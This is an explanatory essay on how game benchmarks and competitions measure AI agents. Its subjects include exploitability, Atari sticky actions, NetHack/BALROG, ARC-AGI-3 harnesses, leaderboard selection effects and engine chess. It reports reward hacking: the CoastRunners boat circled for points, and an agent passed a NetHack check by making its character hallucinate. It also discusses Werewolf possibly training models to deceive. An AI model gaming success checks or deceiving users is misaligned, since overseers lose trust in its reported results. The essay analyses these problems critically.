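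Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report that a network combining both types cut the ring attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. They used 24 recorded games and did not train a new attacker against their network, so the result is evidence that it resists a known attack, as the earlier defences also did.

### An absolute score, and its limits

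Unlike a rating, a competitive game's exploitability score doesn't depend on who else enters. The rules of the game determine *v*, and the worst case covers every possible opponent, so a newcomer can't change the result. The 2015 hold'em strategy still has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind, whatever poker programs have appeared since. Measuring exploitability can also reveal weaknesses that ordinary play doesn't. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before them.

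Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only when a game is small enough for a computer to work through all of it. Doing so for limit hold'em took exceptional effort, and most exact results come from research games such as Leduc, which has 288 decision points. *NashPG* (2025) computes exact values for Leduc and an even smaller poker game, but trains an attacker for each larger game. *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* (2026) reports exploitability for its games with hidden information and a relative rating for its other games.

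A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker might win more. If a win in Go counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the attacker plays both colours equally often, the fair average is 0. A win rate of 97.3% gives an average of about 0.95 per game, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1. A stronger attack could add at most about 0.05.

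A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Against the program that had trained for nine rounds, one attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, while another won 42% even when the program searched 16 times as much. Testing with only the first attacker could have made the program look nearly safe. An estimate of how often an agent can be beaten therefore depends on who has attacked it so far and how much computing power they used, and it can rise when a new attacker appears.

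The guarantee also weakens with more than two players. Zero exploitability then means only that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In three-player poker, two players could still cooperate against an agent that neither could exploit separately.

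## Where the difficulty comes from and when each test stops telling agents apart

The designers of a fixed game set its difficulty before any agent plays it, while the difficulty of a competition depends on the other entrants. Both kinds of test can stop telling agents apart, though for different reasons.

A fixed game stops telling agents apart when it is too easy or too hard for them. *Saturation* means that the best agents all score near the top, so the test no longer separates them. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at the same 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, its oldest set of puzzles. On ARC-AGI-3, it lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 35%, possibly with different harnesses. The newer test separated two models that the older one could not, but its best score rose from 0.5% to nearly 100% in less than six months. If a game is so hard that every agent scores near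 zero, real differences in ability don't show either.

### Atari and memorised moves

The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of about 60 games for the Atari 2600 console, and hundreds of papers have used it to test learning agents. The console had no source of randomness, so each game began in the same state and the same actions always led to the same result. An agent could therefore score well by memorising one sequence of joystick moves, without looking at the screen.

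Machado, Bellemare and colleagues demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) with a program called the Brute. It records every sequence of actions it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better sequence. In an earlier test that used a different procedure, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

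Their remedy is *sticky actions*. At each time step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent that reacts to the screen can adjust, but a memorised sequence soon stops matching what is happening in the game. The table compares the Brute with DQN, a DeepMind agent that learned to play from the screen image.

| Game | Brute, no sticky actions | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
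|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |

On the first two games, the Brute's scores fell from about twice DQN's to less than a quarter of them, while DQN's scores barely changed.

Some researchers had instead made the agent wait for a random number of frames at the start, but the game was deterministic after that, so a program like the Brute could still do well. Others had replaced a few of the agent's actions with random ones, which is unfair in a game like Q\*bert, where the player loses a life for one wrong jump. With sticky actions, an agent near an edge can probably stay safe by stopping early. *Dopamine* (2018), a widely used software framework for training such agents, turned sticky actions on by default.

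### Superhuman compared with whom

Atari researchers usually put random play at 0% and a human baseline at 100%, and called an agent superhuman if it scored above 100%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) puts the human world records on the same scale. The median record is about 4,400%, so the baseline players played more like beginners than experts.

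Rainbow, a leading agent at the time, had a median score of about 200% on the old scale but 4.2% on a scale where the world record is 100%, and it beat the record in two of 58 games. After retraining with sticky actions and the other safeguards that Machado and colleagues recommend, its median fell to 2.6% and it beat one record. Balduzzi and colleagues had already cast doubt on the superhuman label by reweighting the games. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the old baseline on all 57 games of the usual set, so counting the games above that baseline could no longer separate the best agents.

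The time limit also caused saturation. Most researchers stopped each game after 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies and collects points until time runs out, so several leading agents had almost the same score. The limit also ruled out the hours of play that the human records took. Toromanoff and colleagues pointed out that the saturation gets worse as agents improve, because more of them reach the limit in more games, and proposed stopping a game only after five minutes without any reward. Without the 30-minute limit, Rainbow beat three records instead of one, but its median rose only from 2.6% to 2.8%. The limit had obscured differences in a few games, but in most of the others Rainbow was far below the records anyway.

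### Generated levels: NetHack and BALROG

Designers can also prevent memorisation by having the game build a new level each time. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, does this. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and escape with it, and death ends the game for good. Learning to win usually takes people years. The NetHack Learning Environment adapts the game for AI agents.

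*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) combines NetHack with five easier games that also generate their levels. In BabyAI, the agent follows instructions such as "go to the blue ball". TextWorld is a text adventure, Crafter is a simple game similar to Minecraft, Baba Is AI is a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules, and MiniHack consists of short tasks built from NetHack. Every game has a score from 0 to 100.

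The table shows that some games in the suite have become less able to tell agents apart than others. The 2026 column gives the highest scores in the leaderboard data that Zhou collected on 3 August 2026 and reported in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). These data don't include Baba Is AI.

| Game | Time people need to master it | GPT-4o (2024) | Best listed in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
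| BabyAI | Seconds | 77.6 | 100.0 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| TextWorld | Minutes | 39.3 | 75.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Thinking) |
| Crafter | Hours | 33.1 | 57.3 (Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) |
| MiniHack | Hours | 10.0 | 40.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| NetHack | Years | 0.4 | 6.8 (Gemini 3 Pro) |

BabyAI is saturated. The top three models scored 96%, 98% and 100%, and their margins of error suggest about 50 attempts each, so they differ by one or two failures. Generating new levels did not prevent saturation, because a model that can follow simple instructions can do so on any level.

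NetHack had the opposite problem, with scores close to zero. When BALROG launched in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview led on the game with about 1.6%. On the suite's results page for the game, BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, the next four models score between 0.31% and 0.37%, and for three of them the margin of error is as large as the score. Zhou got similarly low scores in 2026 when he had DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrite its own harness. The new harness raised the model's score from 42 to 81 on BabyAI and from 12 to 45 on Crafter, but only from 0 to 0.2 on NetHack. The game was so hard for this model that its scores showed almost nothing about which changes to the harness helped.

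#### NetHack since August 2026

Zhou's table contains no model newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the 6.8% is a poor estimate of what AI can now do in NetHack. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won the game on a public server, on its third attempt and after 37,140 turns. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes this as the first recorded win by a language-model agent, as far as the author could determine. In January, models had struggled with a harness that Kenny built by hand, whereas Astra wrote the whole harness itself.

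The win doesn't belong in the BALROG table because Astra could consult outside material, including the game's source code, while BALROG's standard test gives a model the rules, a list of actions and its recent history. One win in three attempts is also weak evidence about how often Astra would win. But it does show that an agent can win NetHack, so a test that gives agents this much freedom could tell the strongest ones apart.

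BALROG's measure of progress may not suit such agents. As *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) explains, BALROG estimates the chance that a human player at the same stage would win. It makes one estimate from the dungeon level and another from the character's experience level, and takes the higher. It doesn't use the game's own points because they are a poor guide to progress.

BALROG's scoring rule could overrate a reckless agent. *Agent Plasticity* (2026), a study of how agents improve with experience, describes a game in which Claude Opus 5.5 dug down to dungeon level 11 at experience level 1 and died with 576 points. The rule would count that depth as progress, although a human who gets that far usually has a much stronger character. In a later game, after more experience, Opus 5.5 scored 25,822 points. Generated levels don't remove scoring flaws either. In one NetHack task from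 *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an agent passed the success check by making its character hallucinate.

#### Difficulty settings

Designers can keep a fixed game useful as a benchmark for longer by giving it several levels of difficulty. Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark does this with Slay the Spire, a card game in which each run is different. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading models could barely win a few months earlier but now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. This leaves little room to separate the best models at the easiest setting but plenty at the hardest.

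The difficulty setting therefore matters when someone announces that AI has beaten a game. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports that the agents played on Easy and died 605 times. They did complete a long game in a generated world, but this run didn't test them on the harder settings.

### Supplying new games

Generated levels change the layout of a game but keep its rules. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) try to keep supplying new games as well. They started from about 7,500 entries in Apple's App Store charts for 15 countries, along with popular independent games from the Steam store. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then picked the ones that people can play within a few minutes, that have a numerical score and that a programmer could rebuild in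 JavaScript, which left 100 games.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each game. Automated tests checked for bugs, and then a researcher played the game and asked the model for changes, on average about five times. The process took around 30 minutes per game. Players can request variants with new rules. The organisers publish 10% of the games and keep the rest private.

To set the baseline, 106 people each played ten games for two minutes per game, so each game had about ten human players. Seven AI models also got two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while the model chose its next actions. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median.

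That figure is a geometric mean, so very low scores in some games reduce it sharply. The researchers set the human median in each game to 100, raise any score below 1 to 1, multiply the 100 scores together and take the hundredth root. An agent that matched the median human in half the games and scored nothing in the other half would get √(100 × 1), or 10, so an agent could play many games well and still score 8.5 overall. The models instead scored almost nothing in 30% to 40% of the games and typically 10% to 30% of the human median in the rest.

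The new games showed no statistically significant differences among the top six models. These models were of the GPT-5.2 generation and were tested by February 2026, so the 8.5% should not be taken as a current result. ARC-AGI-3 scores were below 1% a month later.

New games protect a benchmark from memorised solutions but not necessarily from saturation. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 were new to the agents that scored close to 100% on them. An agent that learns short casual games quickly would probably do well on the next hundred that the GameStore produces. Ying and colleagues want to add longer and more complex games, which their present filter excludes. Their scoring can still measure improvement above the human median, because an agent can score up to 100 times that median in each game.

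### Whether opponents keep a competition hard

A competition gets harder as agents improve, but only if its pool contains opponents that are strong and varied enough. Kelly, writing for Google DeepMind, calls games a proving ground "where difficulty scales with the level of competition". A competition avoids saturation in the sense that no agent can reach a maximum score and stay there. If a rival catches up, the leader's win rate falls back towards 50%.

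Suppose two agents each beat everyone else in a weak pool 100 times out of 100. Only games between the two can show which is better. Even those games wouldn't show how far ahead of the pool they are, because the Elo formula predicts a perfect score only for an infinite lead.

A pool of opponents may also be strong but uniform. KataGo trained against copies of itself until it was far better than any human, yet it never learned to defend its rings of stones. A tournament among copies of KataGo would be very hard for a human to win but would not test that weakness. The language models in Game Arena's chess matches were also uniform, though less so. They kept choosing the same opening until the organisers imposed others.

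#### Ratings without a fixed reference

Even if the agents do get stronger, their ratings may not rise. Elo determines only the gaps between players' ratings, so if every agent in a pool improves by the same amount, no rating changes. Ratings can also fall when no agent has got worse. Suppose the organisers keep the average at 1500 in a pool of two agents, rated 1400 and 1600, and a new agent enters that is 400 points stronger than the better one. To keep the gaps and the average, the ratings have to become 1233, 1433 and 1833, so the two old agents lose 167 points each without playing any differently.

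The remedy is to keep some unchanged agents in every pool and hold their ratings fixed, much as Game Arena does with the average rating of 15 models. A single reference agent would not be enough for long, because an agent rated 1,200 points higher should lose only about one game in 1,000, and measuring the gap would take thousands of games. The organisers need reference agents at several levels, and have to add stronger ones as the pool improves. Because each reference agent stays the same, a competition that tracks progress over the years relies partly on a fixed test, as a fixed game does.

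### Circles and the spinning top

An agent that trains against earlier versions of itself can also go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, so that each version beats the last but none is better than the first. How often this happens depends on the game and on how strong the players are.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the games people enjoy share the shape of a spinning top. Its height represents the strength of strategies, and its width at each height represents how many strategies of that strength beat each other in cycles. The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everybody. The middle is wide because average players can have many styles, each with its own weaknesses. The shape narrows again near the top because the strongest strategies have few weaknesses left for rivals to exploit, so results there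 depend mostly on skill.

The researchers tested this on eight small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on boards of 3 by 3 and 4 by 4. For each game, they created about 1,000 agents. Some searched a set number of moves ahead and moved at random if the search did not reach the end of the game. Others chose moves by simulating between 10 and 1,000 games. The researchers made some agents try to lose, in order to fill in the bottom of the shape. They then worked out the result of every pairing.

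They measured the width with *Nash clustering*. They found the mix of agents that no other mix beats on average, put the agents in that mix into a first cluster, removed them and repeated the process with the rest. Suppose the agents are rock, paper, scissors and a fourth that loses to all three. The first cluster contains rock, paper and scissors, and the second only the loser. If the results had no circles, so that each agent beat every agent below it, each cluster would contain one agent.

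In all eight games, the biggest clusters were at medium strength. The same was true of 900 agents from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. In Blotto and Kuhn poker, two games that researchers use to study game theory, the clusters instead grew larger as the players got stronger. Blotto players divide their forces between several fields, and a strong player has to be unpredictable. Kuhn poker is played with three cards.

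The evidence for a narrow top is weaker than it looks. On a tiny board, an agent that searches deeply enough reaches the end of the game in its search and makes no random moves. The 50 agents with that search depth then play identically, and the researchers removed duplicates, so part of the narrowing may come from how they made the agents. Czarnecki and colleagues also acknowledge a bias in the AlphaStar data: later AlphaStar agents were trained to beat earlier ones, which makes the earliest look as if they lose to everybody.

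Full-size games provably contain long cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next. In Go, each player can use half the board to spell out an identity number with its stones. The two players then look up in a prearranged table which of them should resign. Since the table can contain any pattern of results, there is a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No sensible player would use any of these strategies, so the proof doesn't show that cycles matter in practice.

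KataGo's losses to a program that amateurs can beat also show that an agent can be stronger than all humans without being at the narrow top. This is consistent with the hypothesis, because KataGo is still far from perfect play, but organisers can't assume that circles have disappeared just because the players are superhuman.

#### How many opponents are enough

Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated training with these agents. They started with a group of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with a new agent that beat the group on average. To make the test hard, they always chose the weakest agent that qualified. In every board game, small groups kept cycling through the same strategies. Above a certain size, which differed between games, the group almost always reached the best strategies.

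Two artificial games served as comparisons. No group size helped in the game where results are purely circular, while a single opponent was enough in the game where results follow Elo ratings exactly. A win over the previous version is therefore good evidence of progress only if the game has few cycles at that level or the agent also beats a wide range of other opponents.

### Draws in engine chess

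A competition between near-perfect players can also saturate if perfect play leads to a draw. Two programs that follow the checkers proof would draw every game, so each would score 50% and their ratings would be equal however many games they played.

Nobody has solved chess, but the best chess programs, known as engines, draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position. Suppose engine A wins three games out of 100 against engine B, loses one and draws 96. Its score is 51%, which corresponds to a lead of about 7 Elo points. But even if the engines were equally strong, A would win at least three of four decisive games 5 times out of 16. It would take many more games to tell whether A is better.

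Engine tournaments such as the Top Chess Engine Championship therefore choose the openings themselves. They pick positions that favour one side, and each pair of engines plays every opening twice, with the colours swapped. How much the opening favours White matters a great deal. Suppose again that A is slightly better than B:

| Opening | A plays White | B plays White | Score over both games |
|---|---|---|---|
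| Balanced | Draw | Draw | 1–1 |
| White is close to winning | A wins | Draw | 1½–½ to A |
| White is clearly winning | A wins | B wins | 1–1 |

The most lopsided opening produces the highest number of decisive games but separates the engines no better than the balanced one. The useful openings lie near the border between a draw and a win, where a small difference in skill can change the result. As engines improve, they defend more of these positions successfully, so the organisers have to find harder ones.

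The size of a rating gap then depends on the choice of openings. If every opening gave the middle result in the table, A would score 75% and lead by about 190 Elo points, but the same two engines would have equal ratings if the openings were balanced. Language models don't have this problem yet, because their chess ratings in Game Arena are so spread out that ordinary games easily separate most of them.

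## What each kind of test rewards researchers for building

A team that wants a high place on a leaderboard can make its agent better in general or prepare it for that one test, and preparing for the test often takes less work. Asking how a team could get the highest score under the scoring rule helps predict what it will do. In a fixed game, it would study the game, the harness and the scoring, and in a competition it would also study the other entrants.

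In 2011, Schaul and colleagues sketched a general test based on games. They wanted to give credit for learning, but scoring agents on their improvement between early and late attempts would reward them for playing as badly as possible at first. They therefore proposed an unscored practice phase, with each agent deciding when to begin the scored phase. They also rejected dividing an agent's reward by the time it used, because an agent that acted at random but extremely fast could turn a tiny reward into a large score.

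### The boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of an agent earning points in an unintended way. The agent was trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the points come from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

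DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to explain *shaping rewards*, which are payments for steps on the way to a goal. They make learning easier, but they can also change which strategy pays best. One safe way to pay them is to give every position a value Φ, such as the distance covered along the course, and pay for each move

payment = Φ(next position) − Φ(current position).

If early and late rewards count equally, a boat that returns to its starting point receives zero total reward for the trip, because the gains and losses cancel. Fixed rewards for hitting targets don't cancel this way, so they don't prevent the boat from gaining reward by going in circles.

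The learning algorithm made the boat go in circles, which no one at OpenAI intended, because exploiting the flaw raised the score. A team of people trying to raise a score can find such flaws in the same way.

### Harnesses for ARC-AGI-3's public games

Anyone can study the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, and by July 2026 several outside teams had built harnesses that scored about 99% on them. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the same games.

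Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model decide which parts of the grid are objects, write the game's rules as a program, check that program against the moves so far, and use it to plan. They report scores of 98.98% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Part of that result comes from second attempts. Zeng and colleagues ran every game once, reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting, and kept the better score. Keeping the better score would raise the total even without a stronger model. Suppose an agent scores 60 or 100 on a game with equal probability, for an average of 80. If it replays the game after scoring 60 and keeps the better result, it ends with 100 three times out of four, and its average rises to 90. The people who supplied the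 human baseline had one attempt at each game.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists other harnesses, with scores that their builders reported themselves. All of these are for the public games.

| Harness | Date listed (2026) | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTeam | 4 May | 38.1% | $18,000 |
| NOOA | 9 July | 85.1% | $332 |
| baseline1 | 15 July | 99.0% | $400 |
| Retrodict | 19 July | 99.9% | $654 |
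| Tycho | 29 July | 100.0% | $2,986 |
| Human Intelligence Harness | 14 April | 95.3% | Not given |

The last entry is ARC Prize's own and is probably the program that replays human solutions, although the foundation's paper gives that program's score as 100% and the leaderboard doesn't explain why its figure is different. A replay program would be useless on a new game, but this entry ranks above NOOA, whose agent has to work out the rules as it plays. A score on the public games doesn't show whether a program worked out the rules or replayed known solutions.

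The other harnesses may still be good at learning new games. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that its system, NOOA, replaced most of DreamTeam's machinery, including six role prompts and a 4,690-line engine, with one agent and 50 lines of instructions. NOOA scored 50.2% with GPT-5.5 and 85.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model accounted for much of the result. The rise from Sol's official 13.3% to 85.1% overstates the value of NOOA's own ideas, since OpenAI got about a third of that gain by changing two memory settings.

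Hand-built tools also matter less as models improve. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, for example, it began with a program for finding routes, added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened on the screen. A team that had spent months writing such tools by hand would have gained little over one that waited for the better model.

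### How organisers discourage preparation

Task-specific overfitting is one of the two kinds of preparation that ARC Prize distinguishes in *ARC-AGI-3*. It means tuning an agent to the public games and then testing it on them, which held-out games prevent. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) presents another harness that writes each game's rules as a program. The paper treats the private games as the decisive test of whether the harness's tools are general or have adapted to the public games.

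*Domain-specific overfitting* means building an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for instance by training it on many home-made imitations. Held-out games are a weaker defence against this, because such training may help on them too. The foundation therefore keeps two leaderboards. The official one is for general-purpose models and never shows scores from the public games. The community one accepts specialised harnesses, and the foundation rarely checks their results.

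ARC Prize does not intend the separation to stop work on harnesses. It expects the most general ideas to end up inside the models, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons in steps before it answers. Outside researchers first used it with GPT-3, and OpenAI later trained its o1 model to reason this way by default.

A few community entries can also move to the official side. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires them to be open source, pass a code review, finish within 12 hours and cost at most $10,000 to run. Their scores on the public and semi-private games must also be within 15 percentage points of each other, so a harness that scores 99% on the public games would need at least 84% on the semi-private ones, which its builders have never seen. A team that targets the hidden games can lose its results and be barred from future tests.

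Under the same policy, commercial models qualify only if the service that offers them earns more than $10 million a month. The reasoning is that a company with so many customers needs a model that is good at many things, so it gains less from tuning one to a benchmark. This safeguard is weak because the companies behind the leading models easily pass the revenue test, yet ARC Prize suspects that those models were trained on puzzles resembling its earlier benchmarks.

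### ARC Prize 2026

The foundation's annual contest adds money to these rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* sets out $850,000 in prizes for the ARC-AGI-3 track in 2026:

- $700,000 for the first eligible agent to score 100%, carried over to the next contest if nobody wins it
- $75,000 for the five best scores, of which the winner gets $40,000
- $75,000 for the leading open-source entries in June and September, with $25,000 for first place each time

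Agents run on Kaggle without internet access, so they can't call commercial models such as GPT or Claude. ARC Prize also requires teams to publish their code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Since 2025, teams have had to do this before they receive their official private scores. Otherwise, a team could see its score and then give up the prize because it thought its method was worth more as a secret.

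The payments in June and September address a related problem, because without them it would be sensible for teams to wait before publishing. A team that publishes halfway through the contest gives its rivals an agent to improve on, and one of them may beat it in November.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results the foundation announced on 4 December. Tufa Labs, a small research lab, won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, an entrant called Fields Model came second, and the $700,000 prize went unclaimed. GPT-6.2 Astra scored a similar 70.3% in the Standard harness, but this doesn't show that the winner's model was as capable as Astra, because the contest used different private games and let entrants build harnesses specifically for ARC-AGI-3.

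#### A change in scoring and a change in design

Tufa Labs had also won a preview contest in 2025, with a completely different kind of agent. StochasticGoose, which scored 12.58%, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried those actions to search for a win. Searching widely worked well because the contest did not penalise extra actions. According to MLST, a podcast that Tufa Labs sponsors, the approach collapsed once the organisers added unseen games and began to score how few actions an agent used.

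The lab's next agent, The Duck, won the June prize. ARC Prize describes it as a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, that plays by writing and running Python code. It can look at the board as an image or as text and zoom in on a region. When its memory fills, it drops the oldest messages. The team found that hand-crafted tools made the model play worse, and credited most of its gains to better base models and using images.

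The third-placed entry in June supports the same conclusion. Its builder had added a generator that proposed several actions and a judge that chose between them, but the best run had both switched off. The builder also warned that results on the public games were a poor guide to leaderboard results, which suggests that the hidden games were working as intended.

#### How one top-ranked system works

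*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Teams can see this leaderboard while the contest is running, so the score isn't comparable with Tufa Labs' final 72.56%. In 2025, the public and final rankings used different hidden puzzles. Faisal counts 98,208 submissions from 8,466 teams across the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 tracks in 2026, or about 12 per team. With that many attempts, some of a team's best public score is likely to be luck or tuning, which is a good reason to decide the prizes on games not used for the public leaderboard.

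Frieder's agent tests one idea at a time with a short series of actions. It keeps files of rules it has confirmed, guesses it has ruled out and scripts it may reuse, which remain available when its working memory runs out. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so the agent learns each game only from these files and its recent history.

Much of the remaining work went into fitting a large model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, onto one graphics card for nine hours. The model has 176 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. At the usual 16 bits each, they would take up 352 gigabytes, but the card has 96. Part of the model consists of many sub-networks called experts, only some of which process any given piece of text. Frieder removed some experts and stored the rest at three bits per parameter. At that size, even all 176 billion parameters would need only about 66 gigabytes.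 The compressed model was then trained further to imitate the original.

Frieder also moved part of the model's record of the conversation to the computer's main memory, and trained a small model to predict the next words so that the large one could check several at once. A recorder saved the agent's play for later training. One submission replaced the model's parameters with a retrained set after six hours.

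Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score. But the hardware limit clearly explains much of the design. None of the compression helps an agent understand a game, but a team without it would have had to use a smaller model. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives an even tighter limit for contest entries on the older static puzzles, $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. Limits like these reward efficient engineering and keep a rich team from winning by spending more on each game, though the team can still spend more on preparation.

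### Building to beat particular rivals

In a competition, a team can also gain by preparing for specific opponents. IBM built Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov and retired it after the match. The machine had 480 chips designed only for chess and could examine about 200 million positions a second. Grandmasters helped prepare its openings, and the team adjusted the program between games.

Chess programs have remained specialised. Stockfish still examines millions of positions per second, and Kelly contrasts such "specialized super-calculators" with language models, which also do many other things. Schaul and colleagues recall that researchers once expected progress in chess to produce general insights and methods for real-world problems, and conclude that it did not.

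That verdict fits Deep Blue better than it fits games research in general. Schaul and colleagues themselves credit Samuel's checkers program with arguably the first reinforcement-learning algorithm, an ancestor of methods that researchers now use far beyond games. Samuel used checkers to study how machines learn. IBM needed to win a match, and faster search was the surest way to win.

#### Helpers in the prisoner's dilemma

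A team can also change who its agent plays. In 2004, Graham Kendall of the University of Nottingham organised a contest for programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

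A team from the University of Southampton entered 60 of the 223 programs. Its programs began each match with a sequence of five to ten moves that let them recognise each other. When a helper recognised one of the team's chosen winners, it cooperated while the winner defected, which gave the winner 5 points a round. Against outsiders, the helpers defected to keep the outsiders' scores down. Southampton took the first three places, while many of its helpers finished near the bottom.

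An invented tournament of 100 programs shows how much this can achieve. Eighty are outsiders that cooperate at first and then copy the opponent's last move. One leader does the same, except against its 19 helpers. Ignoring the opening moves, the average scores per round are about

- leader: (19 × 5 + 80 × 3) / 99 = 3.38
- outsider: (19 × 1 + 80 × 3) / 99 = 2.62

The leader wins only because its team entered 19 other programs to help it. Without them, the remaining 81 programs would all average 3, since the leader plays outsiders exactly as they play each other.

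The handshake resembles the identity numbers in Czarnecki and colleagues' proof about Go. Such signals don't help an agent win an individual game, but a team that cares only about its best result might use them. Organisers can prevent this by limiting each team to one entry or leaving out matches between teammates.

#### Testing many versions and publishing one

On leaderboards that rate models by comparing them, a company can test many versions privately and publish only the highest-rated one. Suppose it tests 27 equally good versions, and each rating has a typical error of 15 points. On average, the highest rating will be about 30 points too high.

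In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found this kind of testing on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They report that Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models. The second-place rating that Meta promoted belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version the public could download.

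The leaderboard's organisers replied that they keep collecting votes after a model appears, so a lucky rating doesn't last. This corrects for chance, but not for a company choosing the version whose style voters like best, since new voters will probably like that style too. The rating is a fair measure of what voters prefer, but a poor guide to how well the model does other work.

Selective reporting also occurs in fixed games, as Schema's second attempts show. But in a competition, extra versions can also change other agents' ratings.

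### Does Werewolf reward deception?

Game Arena's organisers publish a model's rating in Werewolf as an achievement. The werewolves win by misleading the other players, so a company that wants a high rating has some reason to train its model to lie convincingly.

Kelly presents the game as a way to study deception without harming anyone outside it. A model plays both the deceiver and the truth-seeker, so researchers can measure how well it manipulates and how well it detects manipulation. If the roles are dealt evenly, a model is a werewolf in only a quarter of its games, so most of its games reward it for catching liars.

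This is a good answer to the worry that the test itself does harm, but it doesn't address what companies might do to prepare for it. A model trained to deceive other players would still have that training outside the game, and it is an open question whether the habit would carry over to conversations with users. That possibility is harder to dismiss because Kelly also recommends Werewolf as a test of communication and negotiation skills that assistants need at work. If those skills carry over from the game, skill at lying might too.

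The organisers could weaken the incentive and keep most of the research value. They already estimate each model's contribution in each role, so they could leave the werewolf role out of the headline rating and publish its score separately as a measure of risk. A company would then have to explain a high score in that role, and safety researchers would still have the data.

### Incentives that come from the prize

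One way to tell whether an incentive comes from competition between agents is to ask whether the trick would still work if only one team entered. The boat would still collect points by circling, and the replay program would still score the same on the public games. But Southampton's helpers were useful only because there were other teams to beat, and IBM's preparation for Kasparov would have helped much less against an opponent with a different style.

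Many of the other incentives come from the prizes. An ARC-AGI-3 agent's score doesn't depend on other agents, but the $40,000 for first place does, so every team has a reason to keep its ideas from rivals until the deadline. The ARC-AGI-2 track also had a $150,000 bonus pool for teams that passed 85%, which four teams shared. Each additional winner made the shares smaller but didn't prevent any other team that passed 85% from getting one.

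Publicity can have the same effect as money. OpenAI had no prize to win when it published its own score of 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had good reason to dispute a low score that customers and investors would see. It used the public games, which ARC Prize says should never be used to measure progress.

A competition can also hide some opponents, just as a fixed benchmark can hide its games. The rock-paper-scissors agent that Lanctot and colleagues trained did much worse against unfamiliar programs. Organisers of either kind of test can limit computing power or require open code. But open code has an extra drawback in a competition, because a rival can search an agent's program for weaknesses and build an opponent to exploit them.

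## What the results say about general capability

A team can get a high score in a game by preparing for that one test, so any broader conclusion from the score needs an argument. People often conclude, for example, that a program good at poker can handle uncertainty, or that one good at unfamiliar puzzles can learn anything. Such conclusions also need a definition of general intelligence, and researchers use two quite different ones.

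### Two accounts of general intelligence

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Schaul and colleagues based their games test on this definition and give its formula. If *V*(*a*, *e*) is the average total reward that agent *a* earns in environment *e*, the agent's intelligence is

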